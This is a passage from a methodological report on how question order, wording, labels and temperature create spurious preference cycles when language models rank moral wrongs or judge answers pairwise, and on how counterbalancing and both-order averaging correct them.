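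The opposite mixture doesn't create a cycle. If the researcher asks "which is worse" about B and C but "which is better" about C and A, the ranking is A, C, B. The wording alone can therefore put defacing a shrine at the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, or create a cycle. If the researcher chose each question's wording at random, perhaps to make the questions less repetitive, a cycle would appear a quarter of the time.

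A language model's ranking can depend on whether the question asks for the best or the worst item first. Zhao and colleagues asked models to rank four exam answers from best to worst, and then from worst to best. The two lists were exact reverses of each other only 28 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The second question also reversed the order in which the models had to write the answers, so the change in wording may not be the only cause.

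### The general rule

An effect produces a cycle when it favours different options in different pairs and is large relative to the moral differences between them. If it always favoured the same options by the same amounts, it would only change their scores. A model that adds 5 to the wrongness of defacing a shrine in every comparison overstates how wrong that act is, but its answers still form a ranking. A bonus for the option listed first can produce a cycle because the same option may come first in one pair and second in another.

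Xu and colleagues give a possible real example of a bias that distorts answers without creating cycles. Position affected at least one of the three comparisons in more than 96 per cent of the triads GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, yet few cycles remained after they averaged its judgments across the two orders. They suggest that other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided the outcome. An answer's length is the same in every comparison, so this sort of bias tends to produce a consistent ranking, whatever the quality of the answers.

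An effect can produce a cycle only if it stops A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A from adding up to 0. If each option has one fixed score, these three leads always add up to 0. In the running example, they are 1, 1 and −2. In a cycle, the leads are either all positive or all negative, so they cannot add up to 0.

| Constructed case | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Result |
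|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness alone | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Salient shrine, always "worse" | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Less serious wrong first, bonus 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Cycle |
| Less serious wrong first, bonus 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | C, B, A |
| Rotating layout, bonus 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | Cycle |
| Salient shrine, mixed wording | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Cycle |

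A total other than 0 makes a cycle possible, but whether one occurs also depends on the layout or the mixture of wordings. For example, with the less serious wrong first and a bonus of 2.5, the total is −2.5, but one lead has the opposite sign to the other two, so the answers form a ranking.

An effect changes a verdict only if it outweighs the moral difference between the options. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested the model JEV on comparisons of political statements, swapping the two statements changed the winner in 37 per cent of the pairs JEV was least sure about. The share was 11 per cent when JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and practically zero when the probability was above 0.85. Position effects are therefore unlikely to produce a false cycle among three clearly different wrongs, but they could when two or three of the comparisons are near-ties.

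Zarei and colleagues looked only at triads in which all three verdicts stayed the same after the summaries were swapped. At most 1.7 per cent of these were cyclic, even though swapping changed the winner in up to 53 per cent of pairs. This fits the rule, but it does not prove that position caused cycles in the other triads. Verdicts that stay the same after a swap tend to come from clearer comparisons, which are less likely to form cycles anyway.

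A position bonus does not explain every inconsistency either. Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity both in answers pooled from the two orders and in each order analysed separately, and concluded that order effects were not the cause. The second check is weaker than it seems, because keeping the order fixed does not remove a position effect. The first example in this section used one fixed order throughout, and a bonus of 1.5 still produced a cycle.

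## Counterbalancing and both-order averaging

A researcher can use counterbalancing to find out whether a cycle is spurious. This means using every arrangement of an irrelevant feature equally often, so that the feature's effects cancel in the average.

### The procedure

For wrongs that the model compares by answering "1" or "2", the full procedure has six steps:

1. Ask about each pair twice, so that each wrong comes first once.
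2. Ask each of these questions in two wordings, "which is worse" and "which is better".
3. If the options have labels, repeat all of this with the labels exchanged, so that half of the lists start with "2".
4. Reverse-code the "better" answers. If the model picks betraying a friend as better than injuring a passer-by, count that as picking the injury as worse.
5. Average the results for each pair. The wrong with an average above one half wins the comparison.
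6. Look for cycles among the averaged verdicts.

Two orders, two wordings and two label arrangements give eight forms of each question. Seven wrongs can be paired in 21 ways, so the researcher needs 168 calls if each call returns the token probabilities, or 3,360 with 20 sampled answers per form.

The table shows the log-odds that X is worse than Y in each form, after reverse coding. As before, c is the content difference, p is the position term, m is what the label "1" adds, and v is the salience term, which makes the model more likely to pick X under either wording.

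| Slot and label of X | "Which is worse?" | "Which is better?", reverse-coded |
|---|---|---|
| First, "1" | c + p + m + v | c − p − m − v |
| First, "2" | c + p − m + v | c − p + m − v |
| Second, "1" | c − p + m + v | c + p − m − v |
| Second, "2" | c − p − m + v | c + p + m − v |

Each row averages to c. If the terms were this simple, a single arrangement in both wordings would be enough, at 42 calls. The other forms guard against more complicated behaviour. For example, the model may favour the first slot more strongly when asked which wrong is worse than when asked which is better. Asking both wordings in both orders removes the position term from each wording separately, and takes 84 calls with the usual labels. Swapping the labels as well doubles this to 168 calls, mainly to separate the label effect from the position effect.

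### Why the both-order average has the right winner

Take one pair, X and Y, in one wording. The log-odds that the model picks X are c + p when X comes first and c − p when it comes second. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The both-order average is then:

½ [σ(c + p) + σ(c − p)]

This average exceeds one half exactly when c is positive. The proof takes three steps:

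1. The average exceeds one half exactly when σ(c + p) is greater than 1 − σ(c − p).
2. Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), the right-hand side equals σ(p − c).
3. The function σ always rises with its argument, so the inequality holds exactly when c + p is greater than p − c, which means that c is greater than 0.

The position term cancels in the last step whatever its size or sign, so it can differ for every pair. This matters because Yin and colleagues found that the same model can favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. If each wrong has one fixed score and the content differences come from those scores, the averaged verdicts follow the scores and cannot form a cycle.

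In the running example, injuring a passer-by (A), betraying a friend (B) and defacing a shrine (C) have wrongness scores of 3, 2 and 1. A bonus of 1.5 for the first position created a cycle when the less serious wrong always came first. The next table treats the wrongness differences and the bonus as log-odds.

| Comparison | Less serious wrong first | Less serious wrong second | Both-order average |
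|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| C over B | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| C over A | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The probabilities in the first column form the cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The averages in the last column are all below one half, so A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, which is the true ranking. Averaging also recovers the true ranking with a bonus of 2.5, which reversed the whole ranking in the single-order example. The averages in that case are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.32.

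A researcher who has the log-odds can check the sizes of the leads as well as the winners. If each wrong has one score, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A should add up to 0. They add up to −1.5 in the single order and to 0 after averaging. For longer lists, Pokharel and colleagues describe a way to split the comparisons into three parts: one that fits a ranking, one made up of cycles within triads, and one for inconsistencies that no single triad shows. The third part vanishes if the researcher has compared every pair.

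The proof covers only the winner of each comparison, because a large position term still pulls the averaged probability towards one half. Suppose that position has no effect on A against B or on B against C, but a position term of 4 affects A against C. The averaged probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.56, which still rank the wrongs A, B, C but violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the content differences fit a single scale perfectly. This weakens Chawla and colleagues' argument that order effects did not cause the violations in their pooled answers, because pooling removes such violations only if the position term is similar across pairs. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the problem.

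### One deterministic answer per order

Many researchers swap the order but record only one answer per order, at temperature 0. In the running example with a bonus of 1.5, the model picks whichever of A and B comes first, so each wrong wins once and the pair is a tie. B and C also tie, but A beats C in both orders.

No ranking fits this result, even one that allows ties, because A and C would also have to tie. The model's scale is still consistent. A tie here means only that the difference in wrongness is smaller than the position bonus, and two such differences can add up to more than the bonus.

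*TrustJudge* (2025), which tests language models as judges of text, calls this pattern "inequality inconsistency" and counts it together with cycles in a single non-transitivity ratio. Its category of circular inconsistency also includes cases that are not cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C ties with A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for the answers to fit a ranking with ties. The running example needs one change, such as turning the tie between A and B into a win for A. A genuine cycle of three also needs only one change, so this score does not distinguish the two cases either.

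Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They asked about each pair in both orders and treated a reversal as a tie. Cycles made up 0.0 per cent of triads for every model on both collections, while triads with two ties and one winner made up 3.6 to 29.3 per cent. Treating reversals as ties partly explains the absence of cycles, because a triad counts as a cycle only if all three verdicts stay the same in both orders. But reporting a "non-transitivity" rate of 29 per cent for one of these models would be misleading, because those triads contain ties and are not cycles.

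If the researcher breaks the ties by coin flip, the cycle reappears a quarter of the time, when the flips put B over A and C over B. Asking about each pair once in random order gives the same odds, so the second set of calls has no benefit.

Keeping the ties and giving each of the two wrongs in a tie half a point works better. A then has 1.5 points, B has 1 and C has 0.5, which is the true ranking. The one clear comparison, between A and C, is enough to put B in the middle. Brocai and Becker found something similar with real texts. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict after the swap in only 22 per cent of the readability pairs, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. But the rankings they fitted to the two models' answers agreed about equally well with the teachers' ranking (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Half points cannot help if every pair ties, as all three do here with a bonus of 2.5.

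### Averaging probabilities and counting votes

The ties arise because the researcher converts each answer to a vote before combining the two orders. With a position term of 1.5, the model picks A over B with probability 0.92 when A comes first and 0.38 when A comes second. Counted as votes, this is one win each, which hides the fact that the model picks the first option less often when that option is B, the less serious wrong (0.62, compared with 0.92 for A).

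Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost when each order's judgment is reduced to a vote. Llama 3.1 8B compared pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, and it could also call them equal. The researchers either took the most probable answer in each order and combined the two, or averaged the probabilities from both orders and then took the most probable answer. Averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7 to 73.1 per cent on one benchmark and from 57.5 to 78.1 per cent on another.

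A tie earned half a point, the average score for a coin flip, so merely forcing a winner could not have produced the gain. The two methods also agree whenever the model gives the same verdict in both orders, so the improvement came from pairs with conflicting verdicts, where the probabilities still helped identify the better response.

When the researchers averaged first and then kept only the winner, the mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.240 to 0.265 on the first benchmark, because the method named a winner even when the average was close to one half. Keeping the average as a number gave a lower error of 0.222. This suggests reporting the averages in a ranking of wrongs, so that readers can see which verdicts are nearly ties.

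Reading token probabilities has less of an advantage when the model reasons before answering. When GPT-4o explained itself before choosing, the average standard deviation of its answer on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on the first benchmark. The explanation had almost entirely determined the choice before the model wrote its answer. The token probabilities after one explanation therefore give little more information than the chosen answer, and a researcher has to sample several complete responses in each order to estimate the choice probability.

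### Why temperature matters

At temperature 0, the both-order average is almost always 0, 0.5 or 1, so a fragile preference looks like a tie. Yin and colleagues therefore also sampled answers at temperature 1. The table shows the effect of temperature for A against B with a position term of 1.5.

| Temperature | A picked when first | A picked when second | Both-order average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
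| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Temperature divides both log-odds by the same number, so it never changes the sign of c, and the average favours A at any temperature above 0. A higher temperature is not always better, though, because at a temperature of 2 the answers in both orders are closer to coin flips and the average falls back towards one half.

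When the position term is large, detecting a preference can take many answers. With a content difference of 1 and a position term of 4, the average is only 0.52. If the researcher calculates the error separately for each order, about 250 answers, half in each order, would put that average two standard errors above one half. Treating all the answers as if they had the same probability would require about 2,400, because it counts the difference between the two orders as noise.

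Yin and colleagues also suggest using the shares to compare how strong preferences are, so that an option chosen 80 per cent of the time would be more strongly preferred than one chosen 60 per cent. This is safe only if position affects both pairs similarly. The pair just described has a content difference of 1 and a share of 52 per cent. A pair with half that difference but no position effect has a higher share, 62 per cent.

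### Random order and fitted position terms

Asking about each pair once in random order takes half as many calls as asking in both orders, but it leaves a position effect in every verdict. If the researcher samples each pair many times, random order approaches counterbalancing, although using each order exactly half the time requires no extra calls. Xu and colleagues found that using both orders worked better than random assignment for the stronger of their two judge models but could make results worse for the weaker one.

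A related approach balances the order across questions instead of within each one. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflected the values of ten cultural regions. Ten answers have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they used a Latin square, a grid that puts each region's answer in every position equally often across the whole set. Because no region had a better position on average, this design supports their overall finding that models chose the Nordic answer about twice as often as chance. It cannot show whether a model's choice in a particular dilemma would stay the same in a different order. A search for cycles needs that stability, because a cycle consists of individual verdicts.

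Another possibility is to estimate the position effect and subtract it. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score and sets the log-odds that one option beats another equal to the difference between their scores. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect in 1977, which sports statisticians use for home advantage. In log-odds, their version is:

log-odds that the first option wins = score of the first − score of the second + g

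The position term g is the same for every pair. The fitting procedure chooses the scores and g so that the expected number of wins matches the actual number, both for each option and for the first slot. Standard software can do this, including the package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes.

In the running example, the method works without any swapped questions. When the less serious wrong comes first, the log-odds for the first slot are 0.5 for B against A, 0.5 for C against B, and −0.5 for C against A. The only solution that fits all three places A 1 above B and B 1 above C, with g equal to 1.5, so the fit recovers the true ranking from the cyclic answers.

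However, a model with no position effect and a genuine cycle could give the same three answers. The fit would again produce the ranking A, B, C, and would wrongly attribute the cycle to a position effect. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to swap the options. When B moves to the second slot, the probability that the model picks B over A falls from 0.62 to 0.08 if position caused the cycle, but stays at 0.62 if the cycle is genuine.

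The fit can also fail if the position term varies. If the term is 1.5 for the two close pairs but 3 for C against A, the log-odds for the first slot become 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A fit with no position effect and the reversed ranking C, B, A matches these numbers perfectly. Both-order averaging still gives the right verdict, since the average probability of choosing C over A is 0.37. With seven wrongs, the 21 comparisons outnumber the unknowns, so a poor fit may reveal a problem, but it would not show whether the cause is a varying position term or a genuine cycle.

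*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) covers models in which the order effect can depend on how strong the options are. Such a model might suit Yin and colleagues' finding that the order effect switches between good and poor options. But because it still assigns scores to the options, it can estimate a ranking but is poorly suited to testing whether one exists.

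The next table compares the methods for seven wrongs, assuming that each call returns the token probabilities.

| Method | Calls | Treatment of position | Can it identify a residual cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, each pair once | 21 | Affects every verdict | No |
| Fitted term, each pair once | 21 | Must be equal for all pairs | No |
| Both orders, one wording | 42 | May vary between pairs | Only for that wording |
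| All eight forms | 168 | May vary between pairs and wordings | Yes |

The last row assumes that the researcher averages the log-odds. If the position term differs between "worse" and "better", the average of the probabilities can fall on the wrong side of one half, even though the average of the log-odds is still c. Log-odds are hard to average when they are estimated from sampled answers, because an option that is chosen every time has infinite estimated log-odds.

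### What an order swap leaves in place

Swapping the order of the two wrongs does not correct for polarity, which is whether the question asks which wrong is worse or which is better. When the shrine case had a salience term of 1.5, the model picked it as worse than betraying a friend with probability 0.62, and swapping the order would not have changed that. Asking which is better and reverse-coding the answer gives a probability of 0.08 that the shrine case is worse. The average of the two wordings is 0.35, which restores the true ranking, with betraying a friend as the worse wrong.

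Changing the order of "yes" and "no" does not remove verdict attachment, the pull towards the affirmative verdict, either. Huang therefore describes balance as "necessary but not sufficient" when researchers have to use binary answers. A researcher who asks whether injuring a passer-by is worse than betraying a friend can also ask whether betraying a friend is worse than injuring a passer-by. The pull favours a different wrong in each question, so it cancels in the average if it is equally strong in both.

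Averaging over both orders also leaves sampling noise. If the researcher samples one answer per order for A against B with a position term of 1.5, the two answers tie 60 per cent of the time, favour A 35 per cent, and favour B 5 per cent.

Cancellation also requires the model to stay the same between the two orders. Huang put matching questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning in June and again in August. One measure of its position effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, although the model's identifier did not change. Its yes-no contrast on the same questions was −0.273 both times. If a researcher collected one order in June and the other in August, the estimate of c would include half the change in the position term. Huang recommends mixing the forms over time instead of collecting them one after another.

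### Ratings and free text

Huang also tested two ways of avoiding the binary answer. The first was to have the model rate each course of action in a dilemma separately. In a typical version, the model rated how morally acceptable a course was from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). Other versions used a scale up to 100, reversed the scale, or asked whether the course was right or should be taken. There were 12 versions for each of the two courses. Huang averaged each course's ratings and subtracted one average from the other to get a score between −1 and 1.

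Ratings also depend on the form of the question. Equivalent versions of the rating question typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on this scale, depending on the model, which is much smaller than the largest yes-no contrast (−0.91). About 90 per cent of the variation between versions came from the form of the question and only about 10 per cent from repeating the same version, so a researcher with a limited budget should vary the question before repeating it.

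For seven wrongs, 12 versions of the rating question would take 84 calls, half as many as the eight forms of the pairwise question. But ratings cannot replace pairwise questions in a study of cycles, because one average rating per wrong always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, even if the model's direct comparisons would form a cycle. Ratings are more useful as a separate check on the averaged pairwise ranking and for finding near-ties, where form effects are most likely to change a verdict.

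Coarse ratings can also hide small differences. When Wang and colleagues had models score responses from 1 to 9 and compared the most probable scores, GPT-4o produced ties in 17 per cent of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 35 per cent. Comparing the means of the score distributions instead gave 72 and 69 per cent accuracy, respectively, on those tied pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing.

The second alternative removes the answer code. Huang had models state in their own words which course they would take, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model then classified each response as choosing one course, choosing the other, or making no clear commitment. To check this step, two judge models from different families classified the responses separately.

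The models rarely avoided the choice. Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 responses, and they agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a response committed to a course at all. Swapping the order of the courses in the judge's prompt changed none of the committed verdicts in 2,257 pairs of classifications, so the judge did not reintroduce the position effect that the method was meant to avoid.

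The free-text choices also matched the ratings fairly well. Huang calculated the correlation across dilemmas for each of 21 model configurations, and the median was 0.87. The free-text choices correlated equally well with the balanced yes-or-no answers. This is good evidence that balancing recovers much the same view a model expresses when it has no answer code to follow. It is weaker evidence about close verdicts, because dilemmas with a clear answer can produce a high correlation even if the methods disagree on several near-ties.

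The models in Huang's study chose between two courses of action within one dilemma, whereas a moral ranking compares separate wrongs. If a prompt describes two wrongs and asks the model to explain in its own words which is worse, the model has no label or answer word to favour, but one description still comes first. A researcher who uses free text for such comparisons therefore still has to ask about each pair in both orders.

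## Experiments linking presentation order to cycles

Two studies examined presentation order and transitivity in the same pairwise choices. Xu and colleagues had models compare written answers without moral content and measured how cycles varied with the size of the order effect. Wasson and colleagues had models compare moral wrongs and reversed the order of every pair.

### Comparing answers to instructions

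Xu and colleagues used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, which range from requests for information to coding problems, and answers to them from 20 language models. A judge model saw an instruction with two of the answers, labelled "m" and "M", and picked the better one. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long since replaced by newer models.

For each pair, they asked the judge twice in each order at temperature 0, read the probabilities of the two labels, and averaged the four results. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie.

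The study's main measure counts 14 of the 27 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties in a triad as non-transitive, but only two of those 14 are cycles.

The table shows the percentage of triads that were non-transitive on this measure and the percentage that were still non-transitive without the tie rule. Without that rule, nearly every comparison has a winner. Each row uses answers from a different set of three models, grouped by how far apart the models were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

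| Models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two similar | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst one clearly behind, other two similar | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| All similar | 8.4 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

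GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less coherent than GPT-4-Turbo on the main measure, with rates of 21 to 23 per cent against 4 to 8 per cent. Without the tie rule, all the rates are below 3 per cent and the difference almost disappears. The two judges therefore differ mainly in how many near-ties they produce, not in how many cycles.

GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were similar. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with every combination of three from the 20 models.

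### Larger order effects, more non-transitive triads

Xu and colleagues measured the order effect in a triad by taking, for each pair of answers, the difference between an answer's probability of winning in the first slot and in the second, then adding up the three differences. The total can range from 0 to 3, and is about 1.4 in the running example with a position term of 1.5. The share of GPT-4-Turbo's triads that were non-transitive rose steadily with this total.

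Comparisons between similarly good options produce both large order effects and violations, so the correlation alone does not show that order caused the violations. With a position term of 1.5, swapping two equally good options changes the winning probability by 0.64, but swapping two that are 3 log-odds apart changes it by only 0.17. Triads of similarly good options would therefore have large order effects and many near-ties even if the position term were the same for every comparison.

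A better test is to change the procedure while keeping the same answers. Xu and colleagues compared averaging over both orders with using a single, randomly chosen order for each pair. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced the number of non-transitive triads by 17 to 44 per cent. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models, where it implies a fall from about 10 to 8.4 per cent of triads.

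For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging the two orders slightly increased the number. Xu and colleagues explain that this judge strongly favoured one position, so its probabilities in a single order were mostly near 0 or 1. Averaging brought many of them close to 0.5, which created many ties.

In the running example, even a model with a perfectly consistent scale can produce a triad that counts as non-transitive. With a position term of 1.5, the both-order averages give the true ranking, as shown earlier. With a position term of 4, the averages are 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.56 for A over C. The first two count as ties but the third does not, which makes the triad non-transitive.

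| Position term | Non-transitive with one random order | Non-transitive with both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the violations in a single random order are real cycles, and averaging replaces them with a pattern of ties. Something similar probably happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Few of its single-order probabilities would have been close enough to 0.5 to count as ties, so most of its violations in random order were presumably cycles. If so, averaging removed most of those cycles, since they made up no more than about 2 per cent of triads afterwards, and the apparent increase comes from the tie rule.

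Xu and colleagues suggest that a preference for one of the labels, as well as the preference for longer answers, may have decided GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-ties. A label preference is unlikely to have had this effect with the prompt they published. The first answer was always labeled "m", so each answer had that label in one of the two orders, and averaging the orders cancels any label preference.

They also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions to get an overall winner for each pair of the 20 models. Using both orders produced no cycles. When they instead drew one of the four judgments at random for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. The random version also used a quarter as many judgments, so some of the difference could be noise.

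### Cycles that survive a swap

In some triads, each of the three comparisons has the same winner in both orders. A fixed preference for one slot cannot explain a cycle in such a triad, because each winner won from both slots.

When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three similar models, it picked the same winner in both presentation orders for about 60 per cent of pairs. In 217 of the 805 triads, all three winners stayed the same when the order was reversed, and one of these triads (0.5 per cent) was a cycle. Of the other 588 triads, 22 (3.7 per cent) were non-transitive without the tie rule.

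Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of cycles. They suggest that the judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. That is possible, but a single cycle is weak evidence for it. The gap between 0.5 and 3.7 per cent also does not measure the effect of order, because verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped tend to come from clearer comparisons.

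Zarei and colleagues applied the same filter to newer judges and found few cycles, but the filter removed most of the data. Only 117 to 365 of 800 triads kept all three winners, depending on the judge and where the article appeared in the prompt. The group of 117 contained no cycles, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 per cent.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo explain its reasoning before it chose, or gave it a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain. The table shows the results, out of 805 triads, for the three similar models.

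| Prompt | Same winners in both orders | Non-transitive, with ties | Non-transitive, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct answer with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |

Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order. The judge picked the same winner in both orders for about 71 per cent of pairs, up from 60 per cent. But the number of non-transitive triads roughly doubled, whether or not near-even averages counted as ties. The checklist made little difference when the judge answered directly.

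One explanation is that a judge writing new reasoning for each pair may emphasise accuracy in one comparison and style in the next. Another is that reasoning changes the probabilities that the researchers average. Wang and colleagues found that after GPT-4o had explained its reasoning, it gave one answer a probability close to 1. If GPT-4-Turbo behaves the same way, a pair whose winner changes with the order gives a probability near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other. The average is then very close to 0.5, so without the tie rule, tiny differences decide the winner.

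The second explanation fits where the extra violations occurred. With reasoning, there was still only one violation among the triads whose winners stayed the same when the order changed, although the number of such triads had grown from 217 to 301. All the other violations involved at least one pair whose winner changed with the order.

In *EigenBench*, by contrast, the judges wrote a separate reflection on each response before comparing any of them. Cycle rates fell in all five judges, to between 3 and 6 per cent, and so did order bias. The difference may be that a reflection on a single response stays the same in every comparison that includes the response, rather like a fixed score. But a weaker order bias would lower this benchmark's cycle rate anyway.

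### Seven moral principles in two orders

Wasson and colleagues tested whether a model's moral choices fit a ranking at all. They took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to several distinct concerns:

- authority
- emotional care
- physical care
- fairness
- liberty
- loyalty
- sanctity

For each principle, they chose six one-sentence descriptions of violations from an existing collection, in which people had rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale. They sorted these into six blocks of decreasing severity, with one violation of each principle per block. The first block includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care), and the last includes a mayor saying that a neighbouring town is much better than his own (loyalty).

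Five models compared every pair in each of six blocks, in both orders. This gave 60 choice sets, each with 21 choice probabilities read from the first token.

They tested each set against three models of transitive choice:

- **Weak utility model:** the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so a single ranking fits them.
- **High certainty model:** there is a ranking such that the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair.
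- **General random utility model:** the model may hold several rankings and draw one of them each time it answers. Each ranking is transitive, but the mixture need not favour any one of them.

The same three models appear in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the study of 28 people.

A set can pass the third test while failing the first. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.6 and P(A, C) is 0.4, the majority choices form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can produce these numbers. The reverse can also happen. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 1 and P(A, C) is 0.5, the choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture can produce them. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, so A would always beat C. For seven wrongs, the researchers checked by computer whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings matched the 21 probabilities.

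The next table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets (60 per cent), compared with the 0.24 per cent expected from random answers. The published list of violations contains 39 cyclic triads, or 1.9 per cent of the 2,100 triads across all 60 sets. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had only one cyclic triad. A set fails if any of its 35 triads is a cycle, so a low rate of cycles can still leave many sets without a ranking.

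The high-certainty results show that the rankings were usually weak. DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in nine sets, but each of those sets had at least one pair in which it chose neither option with a probability of at least 0.9.

### What changed when the order was reversed

In 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order changed whether a single ranking fitted the choices. Four combinations lost their ranking and four gained one, so the overall pass rate stayed at 18 of 30.

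In 26 of the 30 combinations, reversing the order changed the ranking or the triads that violated it. These changes varied widely in size, so comparing the published rankings pair by pair is more informative than this count.

| Result in the two orders | Combinations of model and block |
|---|---|
| Same ranking | 2 |
| Rankings that differ on 1 to 3 of the 21 pairs | 7 |
| Rankings that differ on 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs | 5 |
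| A ranking in one order only | 8 |
| No ranking in either order, different cyclic triads | 6 |
| No ranking in either order, same cyclic triad | 2 |

When a model produced a ranking in both presentation orders, the two rankings were either nearly identical or nearly opposite. All nine nearly identical pairs came from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. The five near-reversals, three of which were described earlier, came from Grok, Gemini and Llama.

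In the fourth block, Grok ranked the violations as follows, from worst to least bad:

- **Original order:** physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty
- **Reversed order:** emotional care, authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity

In the original order, the act ranked worst was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel. In the reversed order, it was a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he saw the woman, and running over the squirrel dropped to second from last. Eighteen of the 21 verdicts changed, but neither set of choices contained a cycle.

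This resembles the constructed example with a bonus of 2.5, in which reversing the order within every pair reversed the ranking.

However, a strong preference for one slot does not easily explain the near-reversals. If the slot decides almost every verdict, the rankings should reflect layout rather than content. But in the original order, the five rankings from Grok, Gemini and Llama agreed with GPT-5.2's ranking of the same wrongs on 17 to 21 of the 21 pairs, and GPT-5.2's own rankings barely depended on order. Gemini's original ranking in the fifth block was identical to GPT-5.2's.

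The layout may by chance have put the wrongdoing that GPT-5.2 considered worse in the position that the other models favoured. Wasson and colleagues do not report which principle came first in each pair, so the rankings alone cannot confirm this. Alternatively, a recording error may have matched these three models' reversed-order answers to the wrong descriptions, which would have inverted a ranking based on content. The researchers have published the raw token probabilities, which could settle the matter.

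### Labels, wording and reasoning

The study varied only the order of the two descriptions and always labeled the first one "Situation 1", so the results show the combined effect of position and label.

Every question asked which situation was worse, so the study could not detect a polarity effect, in which answers change when the question asks which is better. This matters most for sanctity, because some of its violations are vivid, such as a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. Sanctity's rank also varied the most, with places at both the top and the bottom. Asking which situation was better would help to show whether the models pick these acts because they judge them especially wrong or only because the descriptions are striking.

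Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because they could not read choice probabilities after a model had reasoned. Reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4-Turbo, so the moral results may not carry over to models that always reason before they answer.

### Pooling the choices

Researchers often average a model's moral choices over many questions before they look for a ranking. To see how this affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, one for each combination of six blocks and two orders, and repeated their tests.

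Four of the five models now passed both the weak and random utility tests. All four ranked physical care violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad, and their rankings were otherwise very similar. Llama failed, with 11 cyclic triads. No model passed the high certainty test.

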